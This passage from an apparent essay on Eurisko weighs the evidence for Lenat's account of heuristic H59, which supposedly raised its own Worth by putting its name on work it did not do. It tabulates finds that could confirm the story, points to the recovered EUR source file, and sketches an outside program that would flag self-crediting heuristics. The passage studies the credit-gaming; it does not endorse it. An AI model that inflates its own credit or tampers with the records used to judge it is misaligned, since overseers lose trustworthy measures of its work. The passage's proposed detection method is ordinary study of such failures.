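### What could confirm the story

Nobody has yet produced a copy of H59 or a log in which its Worth rises. The evidence consists of Lenat's two accounts and of logs that show how that rise could have happened.

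| Find | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Credit records that heuristics could edit | The story is possible; the March logs already show this for the tags on tasks |
| Protected code for credit in the source | Lenat made the repair he describes, and probably had a reason to |
| A saved unit for H59 | The rule existed, and its creator slot might show whether Eurisko or Lenat had made it |
| A log of H59 at work | The event happened, and the tasks around it would show what Eurisko was studying |

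The protected code should be the easiest of these to look for. The source file of Lenat's recovered program is called EUR. In March 1981, Eurisko was loading functions from a file with the same name, so the two are probably versions of one program. A reader who knows Interlisp could check which functions the heuristics cannot change.

If the protection is missing, the file may simply date from before Lenat added it. That would make the file more useful, because the program might then produce another heuristic like H59.

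No report of a rerun, including the one that White_Flame announced, describes this behaviour. A few ordinary runs without a self-crediting heuristic would prove little, since the logs show that the program chooses partly at random which part of a rule to change. Testing for the behaviour would take many runs from different starting points.

A small program outside Eurisko could check each run so that a person wouldn't have to watch it. The program would keep its own log of which heuristic was active when each unit appeared, then compare that log with the names in the unit's record. Any heuristic named on units it had not helped to make would deserve a closer look, especially if its Worth was rising. The comparison would also flag harmless errors, like the one that credited H1 for H1-2's work, so someone would still have to read the heuristic's code to find out whether it was adding its own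 name.
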